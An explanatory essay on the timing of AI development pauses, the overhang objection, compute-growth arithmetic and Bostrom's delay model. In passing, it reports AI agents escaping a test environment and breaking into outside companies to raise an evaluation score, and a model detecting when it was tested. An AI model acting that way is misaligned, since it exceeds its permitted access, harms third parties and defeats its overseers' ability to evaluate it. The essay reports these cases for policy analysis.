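# When to pause AI development: early pauses, late pauses and the overhang objection

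## What a pause is, and what makes it early or late

A pause in AI development means deliberately and temporarily stopping or capping work on AI systems more capable than those that already exist. Supporters think that sufficiently capable systems could cause a catastrophe, for example by escaping their developers' control or by helping someone make a biological weapon. A pause would give safety researchers and governments time to catch up. Supporters disagree about when to pause. Some want to stop before dangerous systems exist, while others would continue until the danger is near enough to measure.

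The best-known proposal is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. The institute counts 31,810 signatures. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to begin an immediate pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. The signatories said they were not asking for "a pause on AI development in general", and they expected work on making existing systems safer and more accurate to continue.

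A pause means that developers stop building stronger models. A company that finishes a model and keeps it off the market for three months while it trains the next one has delayed a release, but it has not paused development. 80,000 Hours points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) that developers could stop building anything stronger tomorrow and everyone could go on using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini exactly as before.

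A pause also differs from a permanent ban, though a temporary halt can be very long. In *We're not ready*, Karnofsky (2023) described the pause he would choose. It would end once it was clear how to go some distance further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and begin again before anyone went past that distance. He thought this sequence of pauses and small advances might plausibly last decades. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a further statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. This is formally a pause because it could end, but anyone who expects the consensus never to form will see it as a permanent ban.

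A pause is hardest to distinguish from a slower pace, such as a speed limit, under which development continues. Many people in the industry have preferred the word "pacing" since the summer of 2026, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, lists that word choice as one reason so many of them would sign a public statement. In an essay outlined in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls for US law to include a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves. He also calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Yet the essay also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as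 UA.News reported in *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). This delay is still a pause, though a short one, and only partial because smaller-scale research at the company continues.

### Compute, efficiency and evaluation

The signatories of 2023 did not say how to measure "more powerful than GPT-4". Later proposals usually use training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. It is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each chip can perform per second, times the length of the run in seconds, less an allowance for idle time. Developers can estimate the figure before a run starts, and a very large run is hard to hide. A group of researchers argued in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, in October 2026, that training a model significantly beyond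 the current frontier (the most capable models) would occupy hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years.

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a given capability needs. It improves as researchers find better methods, so a fixed cap on compute allows more capable systems every year. If efficiency doubles annually, then two years after the cap begins, a developer at the limit can build what would have taken four times as much compute at the start. The researchers in Mint think that a global pause could last a decade or more, and say its length depends partly on how fast efficiency improves.

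A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including when testers use tools, extra training or repeated attempts to get its best performance. A pass proves that the model has the ability, but a failure is weaker evidence that it lacks it, because better help might have produced a pass. Testing how a model behaves is harder. 80,000 Hours reports that outside testers found Astra, OpenAI's 2026 flagship, could tell around half the time that it was being tested. Good behaviour under those conditions is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

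### Early and late

A pause is early if it begins before systems that could cause a catastrophe exist or seem to be the next step. It is late if it begins once such systems exist, or once the people deciding judge that the next step will produce them. Whether a pause is early or late therefore depends on when it begins relative to the onset of danger, not on the calendar date alone.

Suppose governments agree to stop all frontier training on 1 January 2028. One forecaster, Ana, expects the first system able to cause a catastrophe in the spring of 2028. She considers the pause late, and it will be too late if the system arrives a few months sooner than she expects. Another, Ben, expects such a system in about 2040. He considers the same pause about twelve years early, and thinks researchers would spend it studying systems that may have little in common with the dangerous ones. Ana and Ben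 could agree that the right time to stop is just before AI gets dangerous and still vote differently on a 2028 pause.

In 2023, Karnofsky wrote that it was hard to rule out that models modestly larger than the existing ones would pose catastrophic risks. By that assessment, a pause that year would have been fairly late. Others wanted to pause right before AI became dangerous and thought it was too soon. Developers have since trained models far stronger than GPT-4 without a catastrophe, which supports the second view, although Karnofsky had claimed only that the danger was hard to rule out.

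### What starts a pause, and who stops

A pause can start on a date, as in the 2023 letter, which called for one "immediately". A date is unambiguous, but it has no connection to danger unless a forecast links the two. A pause can also start at a level of training compute above which nobody may train. An inspector can check such a rule in advance, though compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. It can start when an evaluation finds a specified dangerous ability and the specified safeguards are missing, which is called an if-then halt. Karnofsky favoured this as a compromise, because people who doubt that the danger is near can still agree on what they would do if it came. Finally, a pause can start after an incident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face,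 to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Actual pauses do not always fit these types. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted Anthropic's delay, and he did not cite a newly found ability either. The company had decided it needed better safeguards to train the next generation of models.

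Pauses also differ in who stops. A pause can be unilateral, where one developer or country stops alone, or coordinated, where rivals stop together and keep to it. A single firm can act fastest. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI halted its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. 80,000 Hours also explains that firms seldom do this because each week of holding back gives rivals a chance to release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers.

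A single state can impose a pause on all the firms in its territory. Karnofsky thought that a US moratorium on training runs above the 2023 level would probably be good if the public broadly supported it, even with weak enforcement and no international agreement yet. He thought a similar pause would be bad if it were imposed by executive order, patchily enforced and likely to end at the next change of government. He held both views with little confidence.

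Many governments acting together could do more. The researchers in Mint propose that governments halt production of chips that can train new frontier models but allow chips that can only run approved models. Firms might also coordinate without waiting for governments, as a group of US state legislators asked them to in a September 2026 letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026).

### The two positions

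Advocates of a late pause argue that rivals, voters and investors will tolerate only a limited pause, so a country that can stop for six months should choose the six months that help most. They think those are the last six months before AI becomes dangerous, when safety researchers can experiment on systems that closely resemble the dangerous ones. An earlier pause would let competitors catch up, and chips, money and methods would accumulate and cause a burst of progress afterwards (the overhang objection). *Pause For Thought*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten about the 2023 debate, calls this plan a "surgical pause". The length of the pause depends on the country's lead. If the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years behind, the West should stop for just under two years. The post acknowledges a weakness in the plan, which is that nobody may know when AI is about to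 become dangerous or how long the lead is.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) summarizes the case for a late pause as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also counts the people who would die while waiting for superintelligence, which other advocates tend to leave out. About 170,000 people die every day, many from causes that superintelligence might remove. In his model, people face a constant risk of death before superintelligence and a much lower one after a successful launch, while safety work gradually reduces the chance that the launch kills everyone. He assumes an average of 40 remaining years of life without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it. On those figures, if the chance of catastrophe is 20%, waiting another year raises life expectancy only if it cuts that chance by about two percentage points or more. For most of the settings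 he tries, the best delay is less than ten years, and sometimes zero.

Two features of the model limit its use here. It includes only the interests of people now alive, and anyone who gives weight to future generations will accept a longer wait. Bostrom's short pause also comes just before full deployment, so it is partly a release delay. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

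Advocates of an early pause doubt that anyone will manage to stop at the chosen moment, because laws and inspections take time to set up and systems keep improving in the meantime. Nobody can identify the last safe moment in advance, and stopping too late is the worse mistake because a country may not get to correct it, whereas stopping too soon loses some years of benefits. Many advocates also reject the premise that chances to pause are scarce. They argue that a first pause would create the institutions needed for a second and show the public that stopping is possible.

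Eli Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the US resume only as fast as it needed to avoid losing. His main premise conflicts with the case for a surgical pause. He believes that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and the American lead over China is far shorter than that. If he is right, a country that saves its whole lead for the last moment will still run out of time, though the late plan looks much better if a year or two of work on near-dangerous systems would be enough.

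### From 2023 to 2026

The open letter of March 2023 brought the idea to a wide public, helped by signatories such as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whose support his institute announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (Mila, 2023). Seven months later there was still no moratorium, as Marketplace noted in *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?* (2023). In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, hosted a debate among participants who all thought AI dangerous. *Pause For Thought* reports that the organisers could find nobody to defend a plain six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter. Participants were split between a surgical pause, a pause until regulators were ready, a total stop and no pause at all. The argument returned to the news in July 2026. A week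 after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories, who now number 1,386, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In September Amodei urged companies to slow down, and other major developers backed him, according to White in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

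### When "as soon as possible" means late

The 2023 signatories wanted an immediate pause. Three and a half years later, the state legislators were still asking companies to set up a framework for one. This delay complicates the labels "early" and "late", because a pause can come late even if its supporters wanted it early.

Suppose that agreement takes *A* years from the start of serious negotiations, and that danger begins *D* years from now. Negotiations that start today can produce an early pause only if *A* is smaller than *D*. If *A* is three and *D* is two, people who demand a stop "as soon as possible" will get it a year after the danger begins, and people who prefer a late pause and wait for the danger before negotiating will get it three years after. Negotiations would have had to start a year ago for the pause to come on time. So people who favor a late pause but expect slow negotiations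 have a reason to start them now, alongside people who want to stop tomorrow. On Mowshowitz's reading, employees who thought a slowdown premature could sign the July statement because it asked only for preparation. A single firm might need only days to agree to a pause, but all its rivals would remain free to carry on.

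## What overhang is and how much of it a pause creates

Opponents of a pause argue that it can leave the world less safe than no pause, even if it starts on time and includes every rival. Their reason is overhang, the unused capacity for progress that builds up while developers hold back and could cause sudden advances when they resume.

Zach Stein-Perlman gave a more exact definition in *Cruxes for overhang*, published in 2023 by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. He defined overhang as the extent to which leading laboratories could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and the rules let them. He suggested measuring it in factors of ten of training compute. If the largest training run before a pause used 10²⁶ operations, and a laboratory could manage a useful run of 10²⁷ on the day the pause ended, the overhang would be one factor of ten.

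Capacity can build up during a pause in several ways. Chips improve, so the same budget buys more computing. Investors may hold cash they would have put into larger training runs, and developers may build data centres to serve customers and later switch them to training. Researchers find methods that need less compute for the same result. Existing models also have abilities that nobody has drawn out yet, because good tools are lacking or because it costs too much to let a model work longer on each answer. Developers can use these abilities during the pause unless the rules forbid it, so this untapped capacity makes the pause less complete and adds little to the burst afterwards.

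People sometimes use "overhang" for a different gap, between the number of chips needed to train a model and the number needed to run it. A reader of the post on the AI Impacts blog guessed that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train and about eight to run. On those figures, the training cluster could run 1,250 copies of the finished model. This gap exists with or without a pause, so it is not an argument against pausing.

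### The objection, premise by premise

The AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, made a full version of the objection for the Effective Altruism Forum's debate that year. The argument needs four premises:

1. Chips, money and methods keep growing during the pause.
2. Developers can use them at once when it ends.
3. The resulting burst is more dangerous than steady progress to the same level.
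4. An early pause improves safety too little to make up for that extra danger.

All four must hold for a pause to be worse than no pause. If only the fourth fails, overhang makes the pause less useful but still worth having.

Belrose's case for continued growth rests on hardware. Most proposals, including the 2023 open letter, allow research on new chips, because chips have so many other uses that a ban would be politically very hard. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power per dollar of graphics chips, which most AI developers use, doubled every 2.5 years. If that continued through a pause, better hardware alone would make AI systems run 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty.

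If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could train much stronger models immediately. Belrose thinks a gradual phase-out would only partly soften the jump. The amount of hardware developers could legally use would still have to grow faster than it would have without a pause, or the restriction would never end. Belrose also doubts that governments would keep to a careful schedule once the pause had become a political fight.

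A burst is dangerous because it makes alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, harder. Researchers watch a system misbehave, correct it and try again. When progress is steady, each system is only modestly stronger than the last, and researchers can use well-tested systems to help check the new one. In a burst, they have less time for each correction and may face a system much cleverer than any they trust. Belrose attributes almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to such jumps. Belrose also expected researchers to learn little from an early pause that confined them to GPT-4 and weaker models, since they could already align those fairly well.

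### Two limiting models

The size of the burst depends on how much lost ground developers can recover at once. Stein-Perlman described two simplified models. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause makes every later system two years late. In the other, the level of progress that is possible keeps rising during the pause, and developers jump to it as soon as the pause ends, so a two-year pause delays only the systems that would have appeared during those two years. He thought the truth was somewhere between the two models but said he did not know where.

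He offered some questions to help place it. One is how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained with the same compute in 2018 would have been. If it would have been only slightly weaker, compute matters most, and a developer with a large new cluster could catch up quickly. If it would have been far weaker, developers also need methods and experience that take time to acquire. Another question is whether a laboratory in 2023 could have carried out a training run of 10²⁸ operations, far larger than any before it, without wasting most of the compute.

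Stein-Perlman gave several reasons to doubt that AI progress would fully catch up after a pause. A training run of 10²⁸ operations goes better if the same people did one of 10²⁷ the year before. Stronger models also speed up the research that leads to their successors, earn revenue that pays for larger runs, and attract investors and staff. A pause interrupts all of this. But a pause could also help progress catch up, because it postpones any decision by governments or companies to hold back after seeing a frightening new ability. Still, he judged that on balance the feedback from stronger models speeds up progress, which makes a full return to the old curve less realistic.

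For a burst to occur, the restriction must also end suddenly or developers must evade it. A law might expire, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it after a rival's breakthrough. Stein-Perlman therefore advised anyone designing a ceiling on training compute to plan what follows it, for example by letting the ceiling rise gradually.

Another common objection is that a leading developer who pauses will lose its lead. Under the two models, this objection and the overhang objection cannot both apply at full strength to the same pause. If progress resumes at the old rate, the leader's lead shrinks by the length of the pause, but there is no burst. If the leader can jump back to the old curve, there is a burst, but the leader recovers most of its position.

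### A two-year cap in numbers

If governments cap training compute at its present level for two years and then lift the cap in a day, a dollar will then buy about 1.7 times as much compute as before, given Belrose's doubling time of 2.5 years (2^(2/2.5)). *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites growth of about 1.3 times a year, which also gives about 1.7 times over two years.

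Barnett also cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year, although *The Closing Window* (2026) lists estimates as high as 60. At a factor of three, two years of better methods are worth nine times as much compute. Combined with the factor of 1.7, this lets a developer who spends the same amount as before the cap train a model with about 16 times as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods).

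The cap may also slow research on methods. If the logarithm of efficiency grows at a third of its usual rate, efficiency improves over two years by a factor of about two (the cube root of nine) instead of nine, and the total is 3.6.

Now suppose that nobody pauses, and that training compute grows fivefold a year while methods improve threefold. Effective compute grows 15-fold a year and 225-fold in two years. (The fivefold rate is an assumption. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites 4.1 times a year for notable models, which would make the total about 150.)

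At 15-fold a year, a factor of 16 equals about a year of ordinary progress, and a factor of 3.6 about six months. So at constant spending, the developer comes out of the two-year cap 12 to 18 months behind where it would have been. Cheaper chips alone account for only two and a half months of the recovery. Belrose's factor of 16 from ten years of better hardware also equals only about a year of progress. Gaining that year in a single step could do harm, but it would recover only about a tenth of the ten-year delay.

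Spending makes a far larger difference. Without a pause, training compute grows 25-fold in two years, and cheaper chips account for a factor of only 1.7. The remaining factor of about 14 comes mostly from developers buying more chips and using them for longer. To catch up fully, developers would have to make their training runs about 14 times as expensive as soon as the cap ended. They could do this if they had kept building data centres for customers during the pause, but it would be much harder if construction had stopped when the cap began.

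The factor for methods is uncertain too. Barnett listed 36 innovations in the main training stage of two openly available model families, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the original experiments had used. About half of the experiments could still have gone ahead even if each team had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. This suggests that methods would continue to improve under such a cap. But Barnett could count only published experiments, not the failures that came before them, and he weighted minor and major innovations equally.

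*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* points to a slower rate of algorithmic progress under a compute cap. It attributes most of the gain measured between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the move to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and its training data. On this account, growing compute caused much of what looked like steady improvement in methods. Researchers under a cap could therefore invent as many new methods as before but gain less from them.

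The two findings are compatible, since researchers may discover most methods with little compute while most of the gain comes from a few that work well only at large scale. This is only partly reassuring, because a scale-dependent method invented during a pause might bring little gain until the cap on compute was lifted, and then a large one.

A stricter pause would create less overhang. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restricts some AI research as well as compute, because progress in either one can improve capabilities even when the other doesn't change. If such a treaty were combined with the halt to chip production that the researchers in Mint propose, most of Belrose's hardware argument would no longer apply, but governments would find the combination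 much harder to agree on than a simple cap.

### Later, but faster

Overhang does not by itself bring dangerous AI sooner than it would have come without a pause, because developers who recover all the lost progress only return to the trend they were on before the pause. Dangerous AI would come sooner only if they overshot that trend. This could happen if, for example, weaker companies caught up with the leaders during a compute cap and they all then raced harder, which Stein-Perlman treated as a separate drawback of capping compute.

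A burst can shorten the time that researchers spend with systems just below the dangerous level. Suppose danger begins at 100 times today's effective compute, and the most useful models for safety research lie between 10 and 100 times. The table applies the growth rates above, assumes that progress returns to 15-fold a year after any initial jump, and ignores training time.

| Scenario | Effective compute available at the end of year 2 | Danger begins | Time between 10x and 100x |
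|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 225x | after 1.7 years | 10 months |
| Two-year cap, old rate resumes | 1x | after 3.7 years | 10 months |
| Two-year cap, methods slowed | 3.6x | after 3.2 years | 10 months |
| Two-year cap, methods at full speed | 16x | after 2.7 years | 8 months |
| Two-year cap, full catch-up | 225x | after 2 years | none |

With constant spending and methods improving at full speed, a pause gives the world an extra year before the danger begins, but researchers get two fewer months with near-dangerous models. Most people who fear AI would probably accept that trade. With full catch-up, the pause gains less than four months overall and eliminates the near-dangerous period. Belrose's objection is strong if there is full catch-up and rather weak in the other cases.

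*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Gan (2026), calculates catch-up exactly in a model where the stock of chips grows regardless of the rules on research. The scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it dominates top human experts at virtually every mental task, which takes 18 months at full speed. Compute doubles every six months, but a laboratory needs four times the compute to do research twice as fast, so its research capacity doubles every twelve months.

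Suppose the laboratory pauses at the start for *d* months. A milestone that it would have reached in month *t* then arrives in month *T*, where

2^(T/12) = 2^(t/12) + 2^(d/12) − 1.

For a 12-month pause and a final milestone that would otherwise come at month 18, the right-hand side is 2.83 + 2 − 1, or 3.83, so *T* is about 23 months. The laboratory pauses for a year but finishes only about five months late, because after resuming it does 18 months' worth of work in about 11.

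In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses the same growth rates, the second half of the capability scale takes only about three months even without a pause. By Gan's equation, a 12-month pause at the start would shorten that to about two months.

In Gan's main scenario, the pause lowers the chance of losing control of AI from 75% to about 70%, even if safety researchers learn nothing in the meantime. This is because part of the risk in his model builds up with each month that a powerful system is in use, and the laboratory waits with a fairly safe system and then moves quickly past the dangerous ones. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because the laboratory is then waiting with a dangerous system.

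This result depends on an assumption Belrose would reject, that each improvement in capability carries the same danger however quickly the laboratory makes it. Gan acknowledges that if danger rises more than proportionally with speed, catch-up could add risk, and calls this "the overhang worry". His percentages come from a forecasting group's judgments, and nobody has measured the quantities behind them. Still, the model establishes that faster progress is not automatically more dangerous. Anyone who presses the overhang objection therefore needs evidence that speed itself does harm, for example because researchers miss faults they would have caught with more time.

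### Have other technologies caught up after a pause?

If overhang is a general feature of technology, past interruptions should show it. In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, Jeffrey Heninger (2023) looked for cases and answered, in summary, that there are none.

He used two datasets, one with 135 entries, most of them tracking a technology's cost and output over time, and one with 21 case studies, mostly of record performance. In several hundred graphs, he looked for a clear trend, then a flat stretch, then fast growth back to the trend. When he found this pattern, he checked whether something outside the technology had caused the interruption and whether better inputs had driven the recovery. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully allowed again.

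The closest match to overhang was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other purposes. Engineers meanwhile developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and speeds rose very quickly for two years. They did not quite return to the pre-war trend before levelling off again. Heninger noted that few people spend much money on such cars. With more at stake, someone might have fitted a jet engine earlier and made the rise more gradual.

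Optical cables are a better match because progress paused and then returned fully to the trend, but the delay had a technical cause. One new generation needed three simultaneous design changes, where most had needed one. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933 and then reversed the ban, so alcohol also seemed a promising case. Heninger could find no usable data on production costs, but consumption was lower after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in price.

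He also considered nuclear power, which became steadily cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Its supporters say that lighter regulation could cut construction costs about tenfold, to their 1960s level. If they believed in full catch-up, they would extend the old trend to the present and predict a roughly millionfold cut. None of them predicts that, although the trend would probably have ended long ago even without the stricter rules.

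A reader proposed another case, the limits on warships that the great powers accepted at the Washington Naval Conference. Few countries built battleships while the limits lasted, but aircraft kept improving, and the United States then built aircraft carriers rapidly during the Second World War. By the reader's count, which gave small escort carriers less weight, US carrier strength grew about eightfold by 1945. Heninger looked up naval tonnage and found something like overhang in the US navy and perhaps the Italian navy, but not in any other great power's navy.

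A naval blogger then persuaded him not to trust the figures, which mixed warships with support vessels and seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten in places. The blogger also argued that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war, and that without the war it would not have had 30 or more in 1945, with or without the treaty. The reader maintained that the aircraft improvements still counted as overhang. It is unclear how much of the growth came from capacity built up during the treaty and how much from the war.

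Heninger suggested three reasons why catch-up is rare. First, governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with other restrictions, so the restrictions don't end suddenly. Second, a ban drives away investors and, more slowly, talented people, who may not return when it ends. Third, the technology's suppliers lose a customer. AI developers are among the main buyers of advanced chips, so a pause in AI would probably slow progress in chips too. Jet engines, by contrast, kept improving because racing cars were a tiny part of their market.

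The study is good evidence against treating a burst as the normal result of a pause. It is weaker evidence about how likely a burst is for AI, because very few of its several hundred graphs include an interruption from outside, and only those can test whether a pause leads to a burst.

AI may also be an unusual case. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog, where Heninger's study appeared, argued that progress in most technologies is limited by research on the technology itself, which a pause stops. Progress in AI may be limited mainly by compute, which gets cheaper even during a pause. An AI developer can make up for some missing research by buying more chips, whereas a nuclear engineer cannot make up for 40 missing years of reactor design by buying better steel. Stein-Perlman asked about a GPT-4-sized run in 2018 to bring out how much missing research extra chips can make up for.

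### How fast developers could use it up

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a 2024 post, is the most direct attack on the objection. It separates two claims that people often confuse: that overhang makes a pause less helpful than it first appears, and that overhang makes a pause harmful. The post concentrates on the second claim, which requires that researchers learn most from models close to superhuman ability, and that the rebound is so fast that they have learned less by the time AI reaches a given level than they would have without a pause.

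The post grants that a steady climb has some appeal. If AI makes ten units of progress over ten periods, a steady climb gives researchers time at every level, while a pause followed by a ten-unit jump in the last period gives them almost none. But preferring the steady climb for this reason assumes that danger begins at ten units rather than at two or seven, that developers would gain all ten units at once after a pause, and that lessons from safe models carry over to dangerous ones. If danger begins at seven, the steady climb reaches it in the seventh period, while a pause would still be in effect.

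The author also argues that a pause reduces demand for the inputs to progress, which include chips, methods, and supporting infrastructure such as experienced teams and software for very large training runs. Manufacturers expand more slowly, investors put less into research, and fewer people enter the field. Some steps must also happen in order, so extra spending cannot make up for all the lost time. The author would find a sharp jump more plausible if a pause held back just one input while everything else continued at full speed.

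According to the post, many people who think safety work matters most near the end also expect the final stretch to last only a year or two. For them, a burst shortens that stretch much only if developers use up the overhang within months, or a year at most. If it takes two years, researchers get as much time with the strong models as they would have had without a pause, plus the extra time the pause gave them beforehand. The author concedes that overhang might worry someone who expects a slow, carefully managed final stretch, but thinks such management would require far more global coordination than is likely.

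Defenders of the objection can reply that the post describes a much more thorough pause than governments are likely to impose. A cap on the largest training runs would still let companies serve customers with existing models, and that business needs more chips every year. Chipmakers also sell to game players, scientists and armies. Most research on methods would continue too. One activity would be on hold while nearly all the inputs kept growing. This is close to the situation the author found more plausible, and it resembles what Gan assumes about compute.

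The post cites the 2023 chip shortage as a sign that hardware cannot suddenly become plentiful. But the shortage can also support the opposite conclusion, because if developers are short of chips, a pause in their largest runs gives manufacturers time to catch up with demand.

Replies of this kind can produce very large estimates. If chips and methods each improve fourfold a year and developers can double their spending every year, a three-year pause creates an overhang of about 33,000 times. On Belrose's trend, however, three years of better chips bring a factor of 2.3, rather than the 64 in that calculation. With that figure, methods improving threefold a year, and the same generous assumption about spending, the overhang is about 500 times, compared with an increase of nearly 3,400 times over three years without a pause.

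It is harder to judge whether the spending would continue. *Financial costs of an AI pause* estimates what would happen to share prices if an international agency drastically limited AI development for two years from the start of 2028. The median guess was a fall of 34 to 69% across the AI-related parts of the market. Companies that had lost half their value would probably build fewer data centres, which supports the 2024 post. But this is one investor's forecast for a severe pause. A narrower cap on training would reduce investment less, and so leave more overhang and risk a larger burst when the cap was lifted.

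For the moderate case, a two-year cap with spending roughly constant, the evidence favours partial catch-up, with dangerous AI arriving at least a year later than it would without the pause. Overhang then makes the pause less valuable but not harmful overall. For the pause to be harmful, spending would have to rebound almost at once, and the lost months with near-dangerous models would have to be worth more than all the extra time before those models arrive. The 2024 post ends on this second condition, noting that people who worry about AI and still oppose a pause usually think safety research depends on working with progressively stronger models. People who believe this already expect little from an early pause, regardless of how many chips accumulate during it.

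## Whether safety work gains more from a late pause

The main positive argument for a late pause is that safety research depends on strong models. This argument would still apply even if pauses created no overhang. It combines the claim that researchers learn more from a dangerous or nearly dangerous system than from weaker ones with the claim that such a system can do part of the research itself.

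In the Effective Altruism Forum's 2023 debate, one participant argued, mainly on the basis of the first claim, for a "conditional pause", triggered when models reach a set capability, over an immediate ban on models stronger than GPT-4. The pause might begin when a model could complete 80% of the subtasks involved in copying itself and surviving without human help, with 80% reliability. Because this pause would begin later, safety researchers would have stronger models to study during it, which the participant expected to greatly help many kinds of alignment research. People would also have more experience with powerful systems in use and know more about misuse and social disruption, which are hard to predict from theory.

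The participant thought an even better option was to stop all work towards human-level AI except for one closely monitored government project, but dismissed it as unrealistic. They ranked a plain ban on models above GPT-4 much lower, and were unsure whether it would be better than releasing models step by step and fixing problems as they appeared.

None of this shows how much more a month of pause is worth late than early. Bostrom's working paper does not measure the difference either, but his models show how much the best timing for a pause depends on it.

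### Waiting at a constant rate of progress

Bostrom first assumes that safety work always proceeds at the same rate and that a decision-maker can launch superintelligence at any time. The delay that gives living people the highest average life expectancy is

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

- t* is the best delay, in years.
- p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety work lowers that chance. If the chance falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g), so progress of 10% a year gives r = 0.105, and 90% gives r = 2.30.
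- m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, 1/40, which corresponds to 40 remaining years of life.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1400.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

The best time to launch is when the gain from waiting slightly longer equals the loss, which happens once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). The logarithm measures how far the risk must fall to reach this level, and dividing by r converts that into years. If the risk starts below this level, the best plan is to launch at once.

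With a 20% risk and progress of 10% a year, the expression in square brackets is 0.2 × 0.1304/0.0243, or about 1.074. Dividing its logarithm, 0.071, by 0.105 gives 0.67 years, or about eight months. The table adds two other cases, with the remaining risk and life expectancies from the same model.

| Risk today | Safety progress | Best delay | Risk at launch | Life expectancy if launched now | Life expectancy with best delay |
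|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% a year | 8 months | 18.6% | 1,120 years | 1,121 years |
| 50% | 10% a year | 9.4 years | 18.6% | 700 years | 910 years |
| 50% | 90% a year | 1.7 years | 1.0% | 700 years | 1,330 years |

In the first case, the length of the delay hardly matters. Waiting eight months adds less than one year to a life expectancy of 1,120 years, and waiting two years would lower it by only about three years. In the second case, the wait matters a lot, but about a fifth of the people alive at the start die before the launch, which still has an 18.6% chance of killing everyone else. In the third case, faster safety work makes the wait shorter and far more useful. Very slow safety work also shortens the wait. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the best plan in the model is to launch immediately, because too many people would die during any wait long enough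 to help.

Under this model, there is no reason to prefer a late pause to an early one, because a year of waiting removes the same fraction of the remaining risk no matter when it happens.

### The burst of progress after AGI

The preference for a late pause first appears in Bostrom's second model, in which the rate of safety progress changes when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work, though Bostrom does not define it precisely. He expects a "safety windfall" of rapid progress once researchers have the real system, because they can test it in confined settings, increase its abilities slowly while looking for faults, and use it to help with safety work. Progress then slows because researchers try the most promising ideas first. The table gives the rates in his main scenarios and the share of the remaining risk that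 one month of work removes at each rate.

| Period | Length | Risk removed per year | Risk removed per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | up to 20 years | 5% or 10% | 0.4% or 0.9% |
| First phase after AGI | 3.6 months | 70% | 9.5% |
| Second phase | 1 year | 25% | 2.4% |
| Third phase | 5 years | 5% or 10% | 0.4% or 0.9% |
| Fourth phase | no limit | 2% | 0.2% |

At these rates, a month of safety work just after AGI removes between 11 and 22 times as much risk as a month of work before it. The first 16 months of work after AGI remove 48% of the remaining risk, which exceeds what five years of work before AGI would remove at 10% a year.

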